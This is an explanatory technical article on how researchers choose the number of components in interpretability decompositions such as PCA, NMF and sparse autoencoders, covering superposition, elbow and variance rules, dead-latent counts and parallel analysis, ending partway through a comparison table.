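# Choosing the number of components in interpretability decompositions: dictionary size and rank

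## What is counted: rank, dictionary size and sparsity

A neural network processes an input in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what those numbers stand for. Researchers often begin by splitting the activations into simpler components that a person might be able to describe individually, such as a direction associated with French text or one associated with legal citations. Many methods can do this, but nearly all require the researcher to choose the number of components in advance, although nobody knows the right number beforehand.

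The decompositions all start from an activation matrix X. To build it, researchers run text through a language model and record one layer's d numbers for every token (a word or piece of a word). X has n rows, one per token, and d columns, one per coordinate of the layer. For an image model, the rows are images or patches of images.

A concrete case helps with the arithmetic. Pythia-160M is a small open language model whose layers have d = 768 coordinates. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, trained dictionaries of 4,096, 16,384 and 65,536 components on one of its middle layers, using 500 million tokens for each. The middle size, 16,384 components for 768 coordinates, is the running example from here on. (Papers usually write it "16k".)

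### One factorization, four sets of constraints

The common methods all approximate X by a product of two smaller or simpler matrices:

X ≈ ZD

The dictionary D has m rows, one per component, so choosing the number of components means choosing m. Each row is a direction in the layer's d-dimensional space. The codes Z, with n rows and m columns, give the amount of each component in each token. Suppose a token's code is 3 for component 5, 1 for component 90 and zero everywhere else. Then its activation is roughly 3 times direction 5 plus 1 times direction 90. (Most methods also subtract a constant offset, such as the mean activation, from every activation first.)

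The methods place different constraints on Z and D. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) formulates four of them as minimizing the squared error ‖X − ZD‖² under their respective constraints.

| Method | Codes Z | Dictionary D |
|---|---|---|
| k-means clustering | a single 1 in each row, zeros elsewhere | free |
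| Principal component analysis (PCA) | free | rows perpendicular and of length 1 |
| Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) | no negative entries | no negative entries |
| Sparse autoencoder (SAE) | a small network computes them from X, with few nonzero entries per row | free, usually with rows of length 1 |

Before interpretability research used this idea, *Generalized Low Rank Models* (2014) treated NMF as PCA with an added penalty that is zero for nonnegative entries and infinite for negative ones.

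Constraining the codes can make them sparser, but it raises the error. By the Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem, PCA has the lowest squared error that any m components can reach when the codes are free, but its codes are dense, with practically every component present in every token. k-means replaces each activation with the centre of its cluster, so it cannot express a mixture. Fel and colleagues compared the methods on ten classes of images using ResNet50, an image classifier. PCA had a relative error of 0.54 with no codes equal to zero, NMF had an error of 0.57 with 44% zeros, and k-means had an error of 0.66 with 95% zeros. PCA's directions also shifted the most when refitted on different subsets of the images. A low error is therefore weak evidence that the components are the right ones. PCA can also miss a concept entirely if it appears in every example, because something constant adds nothing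 to the variance.

The constraints also determine how large m can usefully be. PCA can have at most d components because their directions must be mutually perpendicular. NMF stops being informative at m = d, because setting Z = X and D to the identity matrix reproduces any nonnegative X exactly. K-means and sparse autoencoders don't have this limit.

Some formulations do not fix m beforehand. *Structured Low-Rank Matrix Factorization* (2017) describes versions of NMF and dictionary learning in which a penalty on the size of the two factors lets the number of columns adapt to the data. Someone still has to set the strength of the penalty, which influences the number of columns.

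### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE is a network with one hidden layer. It takes in a single activation x (one row of X) and rebuilds it in two steps:

Encoder: z = ReLU((x − b)E + c)

Decoder: x̂ = zD + b

The encoder matrix E turns d numbers into m numbers, the bias c shifts them, and the ReLU function replaces every negative result with zero, which gives the code z. The decoder multiplies each row of the dictionary D by the matching entry of z, sums the rows, and adds the offset b. The m hidden units are called latents, and m is the dictionary size, or width. In the running example, E and D each hold about 12.6 million numbers.

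Training adjusts E, D and the biases to minimise a loss with two terms. This is the version that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, used as their baseline:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the code's entries times a constant λ, and it pushes most of them to zero. It also shrinks the entries that should be large, so Gao and colleagues replaced the penalty with a rule called TopK, which keeps the k largest entries of the code and sets the rest to zero, and trained on reconstruction error alone. JumpReLU, a third design, gives each latent its own threshold and penalises the number of active latents directly. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) used it for the SAEs that Google released for its Gemma 3 models.

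L0 is the average number of latents active on one input. With TopK it equals k; with a penalty it results from training, and the researcher has to tune λ to reach a target. *SAEBench* trains dictionaries at six target values from 20 to 640. L0 is chosen separately from m, but the share of the dictionary that is active depends on both. Eighty active latents are 0.49% of a dictionary of 16,384 and 0.12% of one of 65,536. For this reason *Learning to Read Out* (2026), which fits dictionaries of several widths to language models' output weights, lists the active share next to the raw L0.

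Explained variance is the usual summary of reconstruction quality. Divide the total squared error by the error of always guessing the mean activation, and subtract the result from 1. Figures for real dictionaries show how m and L0 get tangled up in it. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measured SAEs from Gemma Scope, an earlier Google release, on layer 12 of a model with 2 billion parameters:

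| Width | L0 | Variance left unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| 16k | 42 | 24.5% |
| 16k | 82 | 20.6% |
| 64k | 38 | 21.3% |
| 64k | 74 | 17.7% |

Quadrupling the width raised explained variance by about three percentage points, while doubling L0 raised it by nearly four. It is therefore hard to judge from explained variance whether a dictionary is wide enough without also knowing L0. The figures also somewhat overstate how well the dictionary reconstructs activations, because a few enormous activation values contribute to the variance. The unexplained share in the second row rises from 20.6% to 25.7% under the paper's separate measure for the remaining "content".

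Karvonen and colleagues included PCA in their benchmark, with all of its components treated as latents. It reconstructs activations perfectly, but its L0 is about d, so it does not explain them in terms of a few parts. At the other extreme, Gao and colleagues observe that an infinitely wide dictionary could also reconstruct perfectly with one active latent per input, because it would have a latent for every possible activation. Reconstruction and sparsity together therefore set no natural upper limit on m.

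A dictionary's nominal width can also overstate how many latents it uses, because some latents may be dead, meaning that they never or almost never activate. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead if it hasn't activated for 10 million tokens. In their experiments, up to 90% of latents died when they took no countermeasures.

### Superposition, and why width can exceed rank

The case for putting 16,384 directions into a 768-dimensional space rests on superposition, the hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have coordinates by giving those features overlapping directions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the case of three features in a plane, which has room for only two perpendicular directions. The features' directions are 120 degrees apart. If only the first feature is present, with strength t, a reading along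 its direction gives t and a reading along either of the others gives −t/2. A ReLU turns the negative readings into zeros, so all three values are exactly right. But if all three features are present at equal strength, their directions cancel and the activation is zero, so no decoder can distinguish this input from one with no features. Superposition therefore works only if features are sparse, meaning that few of them are present at once.

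If networks do this, PCA has too few components to give each feature its own. Shi and colleagues note that conventional factor analysis and independent component analysis are also limited to at most as many directions as coordinates. An overcomplete dictionary, with m greater than d, removes this limit, but infinitely many codes then reproduce the same activation, because 768 equations cannot determine 16,384 unknowns. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) point out in *Towards Monosemanticity* that only the sparsity requirement makes the problem solvable.

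Rank, the number of components in a low-rank decomposition, can be at most d, so for Pythia-160M it is between 1 and 768. Width is not bounded by d. In the running example, the expansion factor (width divided by d) is about 21, but the matrix D and the reconstruction ZD each still have rank at most 768.

Rank is the number of dimensions the data as a whole fills, while width is the number of directions in the dictionary, of which each token uses only a few. PCA with 80 components puts every token into the same 80-dimensional subspace. An SAE with 80 active latents also uses 80 directions per token, but it can use a different 80 for each token. Data that fills all 768 dimensions can have 768 underlying features or 50,000.

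### Latents are not features

The researcher chooses the width without knowing how many features the network has, so the width is not a count of them. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) suppose that each activation is a sparse sum of unknown vectors g₁, g₂, and so on, which are the network's own features. Training produces a second list of vectors, the rows of the dictionary, and the width is the length of this list. The hope is that every g has a row close to it, but nothing in the loss guarantees this.

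Older papers call the members of both lists "features", which can be confusing. McDougall and colleagues call the learned directions "latents" to distinguish them from the conceptual features that the network may contain. Shi and colleagues repeat a warning from the first Gemma Scope release that 30 million latents would not establish that there are 30 million features, since many of the latents probably overlap. A definite list of features may not even exist. Bricken and colleagues declined to say whether networks are fundamentally made of features or whether features are just a convenient description, although they took the reappearance of similar features in different models as a sign of something real.

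A bad choice of m can produce missing features and spurious components. A missing feature is a g with no dictionary row of its own. A spurious component is a row that looks meaningful but reflects the method, the data or chance instead of anything the network learned.

There is evidence of both missing information and spurious components. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) moved latents from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. Some of these latents improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionaries had lacked the information they carried. On spurious components, Shi and colleagues cite experiments in which SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations.

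A larger m does not necessarily trade one error for the other, because a wide dictionary can use several latents for a single feature (feature splitting) and still have none for a rare one. Reconstruction scores may not reveal either problem. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on between 5 million and 500 million tokens. Reconstructions from the SAEs trained on 5 million tokens preserved the language model's predictions almost as well as those from the largest run. But in one set of SAEs, only 2% of the latents at 5 million tokens closely matched latents from the largest run, and only 29% did at 50 million.

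### Where published sizes come from

Most published widths are round multiples of d or powers of two. Bricken and colleagues decomposed a layer of 512 neurons with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents (expansion factors of 1 to 256) and did most of their detailed analysis at a factor of 8. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) used 3,072, 6,144, 12,288 and 24,576 latents (4, 8, 16 and 32 times d) for GPT-2 small, another model with 768 coordinates. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), the Qwen team's release for its own models, uses a factor of 16 for every standard model and adds a factor of 64 for two mixture-of-experts models to capture finer structure.

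Google's second release shows the role of the compute budget more plainly. McDougall and colleagues offer the same widths, 16k, 64k, 256k and 1 million, for models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Only the 16k and 256k dictionaries cover every layer, while the million-latent dictionaries cover four layers of each model. A model and another a hundred times its size are unlikely to need identical dictionaries, so the compute budget probably determined the widths. The paper also stresses how costly such suites are.

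Some groups have been more systematic. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) used scaling laws (fitted curves that relate loss to training compute) to guide their settings for dictionaries of up to 34 million latents on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Only about 12 million latents in the largest dictionary were alive. Leask and colleagues compared GPT-2 dictionaries with 768 to 98,304 latents, concluded that the choice of size is subjective, and advised researchers to try several widths and keep whichever suits the task.

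## Elbows, variance cut-offs and dead latents

A researcher who tries several sizes, as Leask and colleagues advise, still needs a rule for picking one. Most of the rules in use are old and simple. The earliest come from factor analysis, where psychologists wanted to know how many underlying traits could explain people's answers to many test questions.

### Reading the spectrum

PCA gives each component an eigenvalue, which is the variance of the data along that component. The eigenvalues in descending order form the spectrum, and several rules use the spectrum to choose the number of components.

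Raymond Cattell proposed the scree plot in 1966. The researcher plots the eigenvalues from largest to smallest, looks for the elbow where a steep drop gives way to a long, gentle slope, and keeps only the components before the slope.

The Kaiser rule, which Henry Kaiser proposed in 1960, uses a fixed cut-off, so it needs no judgement by eye. The researcher rescales every coordinate to have variance 1, which makes the average eigenvalue 1, and keeps the components whose eigenvalues exceed 1. The idea is that a component should explain more variance than a single original coordinate.

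A variance cut-off is even simpler. The researcher adds up the eigenvalues, from largest to smallest, until they reach a chosen share of the total, such as 90% or 99%.

Suppose ten rescaled coordinates have the eigenvalues 4.0, 2.2, 1.1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Most people would place the elbow at the third value and keep two components. The Kaiser rule keeps three. A 90% variance cut-off keeps six and a 99% cut-off keeps nine. None of these rules compares the eigenvalues with what noise alone would produce. That matters most for the Kaiser rule, because the eigenvalues of a finite sample of pure noise scatter around 1 and many exceed it.

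In *ELROND*, Skierś, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues (2026) applied what amounts to a stricter Kaiser rule to image generators. They decomposed gradients instead of activations. Each gradient shows how the 2,048 numbers that encode a word such as "dog" would have to change to move one generated picture of a dog towards another. They kept every principal component with more than 2.5/2,048 of the variance, or 2.5 times the average share. This left between 65 components (for "dog") and 95 (for "car").

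They also ran a test with a known answer, training a small generator on pictures of squares, triangles and circles that varied in three, four and six ways respectively. A separate estimator chose the number of components, so this test does not check the 2.5 threshold. The estimator returned 3, 4 and 8. Moving along the two extra directions for circles changed the generated pictures six to nine times as much as moving along random directions, so the generator had apparently learned to respond to directions that matched nothing in its training data. The right number of components for a network can therefore differ from the number of factors in its training data.

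### The bend in a curve of scores

NMF and sparse autoencoders have no spectrum to read off, because each size needs a new fit. Researchers usually fit several sizes instead, plot a score against size, and choose the size where improvement slows.

Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025), in *FACE*, did this for NMF on image classifiers. Their version of NMF adds a penalty when the reconstructed activations change the classifier's predictions. They fitted ranks from 5 to 50 and scored each rank on three measures:

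- Deletion measures how far accuracy falls as they remove the most important components.
- Insertion measures how quickly accuracy recovers as they put those components back.
- The Gini index measures how much of the total importance a few components hold.

On ImageNet and COCO, two large photograph collections, insertion and deletion scores improved sharply up to rank 25 and then levelled off, while the Gini index kept improving. The team chose rank 25, but earlier work had used the same rank, so it is unclear how much the curve influenced the choice.

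Choosing by the Gini index would have led to a larger rank, but part of the index's rise with rank may be arithmetic. Its maximum is 1 − 1/r, reached when one of r components holds all the importance, so it cannot exceed 0.80 at rank 5, 0.96 at rank 25 or 0.98 at rank 50. The method's scores at rank 25 ranged from 0.895 to 0.949, all above the maximum for rank 5. Adding components that do nothing also raises the index.

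In *Med-SegLens*, Ahmed, Mohammed and Asilian Bidgoli (2026) trained SAEs on networks that outline tumours in brain scans, using expansion factors of 8, 16 and 32. The smallest dictionary gave broad latents that were hard to interpret. The largest gave more specific ones, but a substantially higher share of its latents were dead. They chose 16 as the best compromise.

Three sizes give little basis for locating a bend, because only the middle one has a neighbour on each side. Ahmed and colleagues then used factor 16 in all their experiments, including checks on CT scans and photographs of faces. Their finding that models of adult and childhood tumours share 58.9% of their latents therefore comes from a single width, and a dictionary that divides the same features more finely might give a different percentage.

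### Why a power law has no elbow

Some curves look bent but have no real elbow. Suppose the loss at size n is L(n) = n^(−1/2). Quadrupling the size halves the loss, whether the size goes from 1 to 4 or from 10,000 to 40,000, so the curve gives no reason to stop at one size rather than another. Scaling laws fitted to SAE losses have roughly this shape.

A plot of this curve on ordinary axes still has a visible elbow. One common way to locate an elbow automatically is to draw a straight line (the chord) between the two ends of the curve and find the point on the curve farthest from it. If the plot runs from 1 to N, the chord joins (1, 1) to (N, N^(−1/2)), and its slope is

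(N^(−1/2) − 1) / (N − 1) = −1 / (N + √N)

The farthest point is where the curve runs parallel to the chord. The slope of the curve at n is −½ n^(−3/2), and setting the two slopes equal gives

n^(3/2) = (N + √N) / 2

n = ((N + √N) / 2)^(2/3)

For a plot that ends at N = 100, the elbow is at 55^(2/3), or about 14. For a plot of the same curve that ends at N = 10,000, it is at 5,050^(2/3), or about 294. The elbow moved by a factor of about 20 because the researcher tested larger sizes.

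Stretching either axis doesn't move the elbows, since parallel lines stay parallel. Adding a constant to the loss, to represent error that no dictionary could remove, doesn't move them either. A logarithmic horizontal axis, which is natural when sizes double at each step, moves them to about 7 and 22. With both axes logarithmic, the curve is a straight line and has no elbow.

A researcher who has found an elbow can quickly check whether it depends on the range of the plot by dropping the largest sizes and locating the elbow again. If it moves towards the smaller sizes, the elbow is at least partly due to the range.

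### Counting dead latents

Another rule for SAEs is to enlarge the dictionary until most of the added latents are dead. The reasoning is that the network has no more features for them to represent, and some researchers also treat the number of live latents as an estimate of the number of features.

Skierś and colleagues ran such a sweep, training SAEs of six sizes on 50,000 gradients for the word "monster", with 32 latents firing on each gradient. They counted a latent as active if it fired on at least one of the 50,000. The last column here is computed from their counts.

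| Dictionary size | Active latents | Share active | Growth in active latents per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 1,497 | 73.1% | |
| 4,096 | 2,228 | 54.4% | 49% |
| 8,192 | 3,151 | 38.5% | 41% |
| 16,384 | 4,488 | 27.4% | 42% |
| 32,768 | 6,523 | 19.9% | 45% |
| 65,536 | 9,228 | 14.1% | 41% |

They concluded that most of the extra capacity goes unused and adopted the smallest size, 2,048, as the most efficient. That is a reasonable way to save computing, but the table contains no evidence that the features have run out. Each doubling of the dictionary size increases the number of active latents by 41% to 49%, and the growth isn't clearly slowing at the largest sizes. The number of active latents rises roughly as the square root of the dictionary size, so the active share falls roughly as n^(−1/2), which matches the curve derived above.

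The chord rule's choice depends on where the sweep stops. Applied to the share of active latents, it picks 16,384 over the whole sweep, 8,192 if the sweep stops at 32,768 or 16,384, and 4,096 if it stops at 8,192. Choosing the size with the highest active share returns the smallest size tried, because the share falls at every step. A dictionary of 1,024 might well have had an even higher share.

The number of live latents also depends on the data. The sweep used "monster", which had the fewest live latents (1,425) in a separate comparison of five words at 2,048 latents, while "car" had the most (1,880). The sweep's largest dictionary also had more latents than training gradients, so more data might have brought some of its dead latents into use.

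The share of dead latents can vary widely even when dictionary size is fixed. In *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries of 1,280 latents on five networks that predict outcomes for intensive-care patients, using two databases of patient records and the same SAE settings for every network. Between 1.6% and 24.3% of the latents never activated, depending on the network and the database. The second database gave fewer dead latents than the first for two networks and more for the other three.

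The definition of "dead" matters as much. For one network, only 2.0% of latents never activated on the first database, but 63% activated in at most 1% of patients' stays. The two definitions can also rank dictionaries differently. On the same database, the dictionary for the STraTS network had more latents that never activated than the one for the HyMaTE network (295 against 104), but it also had more that activated in over 1% of stays (467 against 413). A rarely active latent isn't necessarily wasted, since it may represent a rare condition.

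Training methods also affect the number of dead latents. Yeo and colleagues used an extra loss term, similar to those in other SAE designs, that trains inactive latents to reconstruct what the rest of the dictionary misses. Without such countermeasures, most of a dictionary can die, as it did in experiments by Gao and colleagues. The share of dead latents can therefore reflect how well training and the countermeasures worked, so it does not show how many features the network has.

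### Does variance track function?

Spectra and reconstruction errors describe the activations, but they may not identify the components that the network uses. *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores* (Schiffman, 2026) examines a case simple enough to check this. It uses twelve small transformers, each with 64 coordinates, trained from different random starts to predict a sequence that moves between four states with fixed probabilities.

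Schiffman's method, algorithmic core extraction (ACE), ranks directions jointly by how much the activations vary along them and how strongly the network's output responds to changes along them. The ranking involves no interventions, but Schiffman tested it afterwards by removing directions from the activations. Removing the top three reduced accuracy from about 0.75 to between 0.24 and 0.27 in all twelve networks, where chance is 0.25. Keeping only those three preserved the original accuracy. Three is therefore a well-supported number of components for this task.

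A 99.9% cut-off keeps three or four directions when applied to ACE's combined measure, and 43 to 46 principal components when applied to activation variance. These are percentages of different totals, so the comparison shows how much the choice of total matters, not that ACE explains the same variance with fewer directions. PCA put the right directions first, since its first three components span almost exactly the same subspace as ACE's three. These components hold 89% of the variance, so the 99.9% cut-off also keeps about forty directions that the task doesn't need. An 85% cut-off would have avoided this, but a researcher couldn't have known from the variance figures alone to use 85% instead of 99.9%.

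In larger models, PCA can get the order wrong as well. Schiffman searched six language models, ranging from 124 million to 32 billion parameters, for the directions they use to match verbs to singular or plural subjects. A single ACE direction was both necessary and sufficient for the behaviour, while PCA's alternative was not both. PCA also failed on the harder task of identifying which of two people in a sentence receives an object, even with the same number of dimensions as ACE.

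Measuring function directly doesn't always produce one number either. On the harder task, between 6 and 51 dimensions, depending on the model, were enough to preserve the behaviour, and to reverse it when Schiffman flipped them. Disabling the behaviour required removing between 16 and 143. The likely reason is redundancy, which Schiffman observed more directly in small networks trained on modular addition (arithmetic that wraps around, as on a clock). With longer training, the cores grew from about 15 dimensions to 50, although the number sufficient for the task stayed stable. Explaining a behaviour may therefore require a different rank from removing it.

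Reconstruction error has the same weakness as variance. Bhusal and colleagues compared their method with two earlier NMF methods, ICE and CRAFT, all at rank 25. The table below shows the results on ImageNet for one classifier, ResNet-34. The last column is the KL divergence, which measures how far predictions from the reconstructed activations differ from the original predictions.

| Method | Reconstruction error | Change in predictions |
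|---|---|---|
| ICE | 0.296 | 0.359 |
| CRAFT | 0.451 | 0.240 |
| FACE | 0.497 | 0.220 |

The two orders are exactly opposite, though with a different classifier FACE beat CRAFT on both measures. A classifier can be very sensitive to small errors in some directions and barely affected by large errors in others, so reconstruction error alone puts little limit on how much the predictions change. Reconstruction error may therefore plateau well before or well after the predictions do.

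The clinical dictionaries provide weaker evidence of the same thing. Reconstructions for STraTS were closer to the original activations than those for a pretrained transformer (a cosine similarity of 0.87 against 0.83), but removing the inputs that the dictionary marked as important changed the predictions of STraTS far less (a score of 0.016 against 0.076). The two networks may differ in how sensitive they are to missing inputs, so we can't conclude much from this comparison. Yeo and colleagues attribute the poor result to the architecture of STraTS, which does not keep information about each medical variable separate enough for their dictionary to use.

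### When an elbow is good enough

An elbow works well when the spectrum has a clear gap, and it works better than a fixed share of variance when the gap is followed by a long tail. Suppose the eigenvalues are 40, 30 and 20, followed by ten values of 1. The scree plot, the Kaiser rule (with the average eigenvalue as the threshold) and a 90% cut-off all give three components. If the tail has a hundred values of 1 instead, the scree plot still gives three, and so does the chord rule, which finds the first value of the flat tail in both cases. The 90% cut-off rises to 84.

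Real networks sometimes have such gaps. Schiffman used one to set the rank for verb agreement, where a single direction scored far above the rest on ACE's combined measure in all six language models. Later tests supported that choice, since keeping only this direction preserved the behaviour and removing it made the models prefer the wrong verb form more often than not. However, a plot of activation variance alone may not have a gap in the same place.

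Finding an elbow also takes little compute for PCA and NMF. PCA yields the whole spectrum in one calculation, which is small for a layer with 768 coordinates. NMF needs a new fit for each rank, but Bhusal and colleagues needed only about half a minute per image class at rank 25 on a single older graphics card, so trying ten ranks on one class takes minutes. A sweep of SAE widths takes far more compute because each width needs its own long training run. Most sweeps therefore cover only a handful of sizes, which makes it difficult to distinguish a real bend from the smooth curve of a power law.

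## Parallel analysis

The Kaiser rule's fixed cut-off keeps components that reflect only chance correlations. Parallel analysis, which the psychologist John Horn proposed in 1965, estimates how large the eigenvalues would be if the columns of the data were unrelated, and keeps only the components whose eigenvalues exceed these estimates.

### The procedure

Andreas Buja and Nermin Eyuboglu published the most popular version in 1992. For an activation matrix X whose columns have mean zero, it goes as follows:

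1. Compute the singular values of X and sort them from largest to smallest. (Their squares, divided by the number of rows, are the eigenvalues from PCA.)
2. Shuffle the entries of each column, using a separate random order for every column.
3. Compute the singular values of the shuffled matrix.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several times.
5. Compare the largest singular value of X with a chosen percentile of the largest shuffled ones. If it is higher, keep the first component.
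6. Compare the second singular value of X with the second shuffled ones, then the third with the third, and so on. Stop at the first failure, even if a later component would pass.

Shuffling each column separately preserves its variance and outliers but removes any relationship between a token's values in different columns. Dobriban and Owen (2019), in *Deterministic parallel analysis*, give 19 shuffles as the default and keep a component only if it is larger in X than in all of them. If X has no real components, it is just one more random draw, so the chance that its first component is the largest of the 20 and is wrongly kept is at most 5%.

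Horn's original version drew random numbers from normal distributions with the same variances as the real columns, rather than shuffling the data. Shuffling removes the assumption that the data follow a normal distribution. Horn used the mean of the simulated eigenvalues as the threshold, which is lenient because the top eigenvalue of pure noise exceeds its mean about half the time.

The method has a good record in statistics. Dobriban (2019), in *Permutation methods for factor analysis and PCA*, cites a 2005 comparison of twenty methods in which parallel analysis and its variants did best.

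### A disagreement with the Kaiser rule

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, treated language models as test-takers and benchmarks as tests, and asked how many abilities explain the scores. For nine models and six benchmarks, the first two eigenvalues were 3.73 and 1.49. The Kaiser rule keeps both. Krakauer also shuffled the table of scores 10,000 times and used the 95th percentile of each eigenvalue as its threshold. The thresholds were 2.91 for the first and 1.92 for the second, so only the first component passed. About 65% of the shuffled tables had a second eigenvalue above 1.49, so a value this large is common for nine models even when the benchmarks are unrelated.

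That doesn't settle whether a second ability exists. The eigenvalues of six rescaled benchmarks must add up to 6, so a first eigenvalue of 3.73 leaves only 2.27 for the other five. In 95% of the shuffled tables, the first eigenvalue leaves at least 3.09. Parallel analysis therefore compares the second eigenvalue with second eigenvalues from tables that had more variance left after the first.

A fairer test of the second component uses a null model that already contains the first. Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026) used this test in *GENSTRAT*, a study of twelve language models playing fifty computer-generated card games. They estimated the noise in each model's results by resampling the matches, then used it to build random tables with either no common factor or one. The first factor explained 38% of the variance, above the 33% threshold from tables with no factor. The second explained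 16%, below the 18% threshold from tables with one factor, so they kept only the first. They caution that fifty games may be too few to detect weaker patterns.

### Perceptible factors

For decades, little theory explained why parallel analysis worked. Dobriban explained it by writing the data as X = S + N, where S contains a few real factors (the older statistical term for underlying components) and N is noise. If the noise entries within a column are interchangeable, shuffling them produces an equally likely sample of noise. But shuffling breaks up S, because a factor makes its columns rise and fall together. This concentrates the factor's variance in one large singular value, and shuffling spreads it over many small ones. The shuffled matrix then behaves almost like N alone, so its largest singular value estimates the noise edge.

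Dobriban calls a factor perceptible if its singular value in the data stays above the noise edge by a definite margin as the matrix grows. He proved that, under certain conditions, parallel analysis keeps all perceptible factors and rejects those below the edge by a definite margin. The theorem doesn't cover factors close to the edge. In one of his simulations, the method sometimes kept a factor with almost no strength, because its singular value was so close to the edge that it could fall on either side.

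Several of the conditions matter for neural networks:

- The rows are independent samples.
- The noise in one column is unrelated to the noise in any other.
- Each factor affects more than a few columns. In a simulation with 300 columns, six were enough.
- The number of columns is large and grows at least in proportion to the number of rows.

An activation matrix with 768 columns and a million rows fits the last condition poorly. According to Dobriban, parallel analysis has trouble with few columns because real factors add to the variance of the columns they affect. Shuffling preserves this variance, so the threshold is too high and the method tends to keep too few components.

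### Shadowing

The same inflation can occur with many columns if one factor is strong enough. Dobriban calls this shadowing. By his estimate, shuffling a factor with singular value θ creates extra noise with a largest singular value of about

θ(1/√n + 1/√d)

for n rows and d columns. A weaker factor can disappear beneath this extra noise even if it stands well clear of the real noise.

Dobriban tested this with 500 rows, 300 columns and two factors, keeping the weaker factor at a strength of 6 while increasing the strength of the other. Parallel analysis found both factors until the stronger one reached about 25, and consistently missed the weaker one above about 35. At 35, the weaker factor had about a seventh of the combined strength, whereas the formula predicts failure at about a tenth.

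The effect is easiest to calculate when there are so many independent tokens that chance correlations between the shuffled columns vanish. The eigenvalues of the shuffled data are then the column variances in descending order. Suppose 768 coordinates each have noise of variance 1, and a giant factor adds another 1 to every coordinate, giving it an eigenvalue of 769. A second factor, perpendicular to the first and spread just as evenly, has an eigenvalue of 1.8. That is well above the noise level of 1, but every column now has a variance of about 2, so the threshold is about 2 and parallel analysis rejects the second factor.

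Shadowing may also have affected results on real data. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) used parallel analysis on benchmark scores and kept five factors. It kept six when it used the residuals left by an earlier processing step, whose largest eigenvalue was 9.34 instead of 11.70. Shadowing would produce this pattern, but the two tables may also differ in other ways.

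### Deterministic and deflated versions

Dobriban and Owen proposed three successive changes. The first, deterministic parallel analysis (DPA), uses random-matrix theory to calculate the noise edge from the column variances instead of shuffling the data. It gives the same answer every time, and in their simulations it agreed closely with the shuffled version and ran 10 to 15 times faster.

DPA is still prone to shadowing, so the second change was deflation. Deflated DPA (DDPA) subtracts each component from the data as soon as it passes the threshold, then recalculates the threshold from what remains. In the example above, subtracting the giant factor lowers the threshold from about 2 to about 1, so the second factor passes.

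The process may then go on to select noise. Once both factors are gone, the remaining noise directions still have eigenvalues of 1, but every column has lost a little variance, so the threshold is 766/768, or about 0.997. The next noise direction passes, which lowers the threshold again. To guard against this, a third version, DDPA+, uses a stricter threshold that keeps a component only if the data are good enough to estimate its direction accurately.

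Dobriban and Owen ran all four versions on genetic data from 1,043 people, with 9,730 sites on one chromosome as the columns:

| Version | Components kept |
|---|---|
| Shuffled | 212 |
| DPA | 122 |
| DDPA | 1,042 |
| DDPA+ | 4 |

DDPA kept all 1,042 components, the full rank of the centred matrix. The shuffled version and DPA had similar thresholds, but many singular values lay between them. When Dobriban and Owen plotted the components, they saw clear clusters of people in at least the first eight and much less structure after that. They concluded that four is conservative and that the other three counts are too high. A researcher who chooses parallel analysis therefore still has to use a lot of judgement, especially when the spectrum has no clear gap.

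### Uneven noise and extreme values

Shuffling also assumes that noise is equally strong in every row of a column. In *Selecting the number of components in PCA via random signflips*, Hong, Sheng and Dobriban (2020) built a matrix with one real component and put the strongest noise in its lower-left part. Shuffling spread the noisy entries evenly down their columns, which reduced the noise's largest singular value. The threshold was so low as a result that parallel analysis kept eleven components instead of one.

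Their alternative leaves every entry in place and flips its sign with probability one half. This breaks up the correlations but keeps the strong noise where it was, and in the same example it correctly selected one component. If the noise entries are independent and symmetric around zero, the 5% limit on false first components holds with 19 sets of flips. Hong and colleagues also describe a stricter "upper-edge" comparison, in which every singular value must exceed the largest one from the flipped matrices, whatever its position in the order.

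Uneven noise seems likely in language models, because some tokens have much larger activations than others. However, activations after a ReLU are never negative, so they may be far from symmetric after centring. Some of Hong and colleagues' results for large matrices do not require symmetry, but the exact 5% guarantee does.

Jha (2026), in *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Dimension under Heavy-Tailed and Mixed-Signals*, handles extreme values differently, using Rank PA. This method replaces each entry with its rank within its column, from 1 for the smallest value to n for the largest, and then runs ordinary parallel analysis on the ranks. Jha compared the methods on simulated matrices with 2,000 rows. The table gives the share of runs in which each method found the right number of factors, for data with 400 columns generated from a factor model. "Heavy-tailed" noise has more extreme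 values than normal noise.

| Factors | Noise | Rank PA | Shuffled | DPA | Sign flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, equally weak | normal | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| 12, equally weak | heavy-tailed | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 12, weak and strong | normal | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| 12, weak and strong | heavy-tailed | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 24, weak and strong | normal | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.86 | 0.01 |

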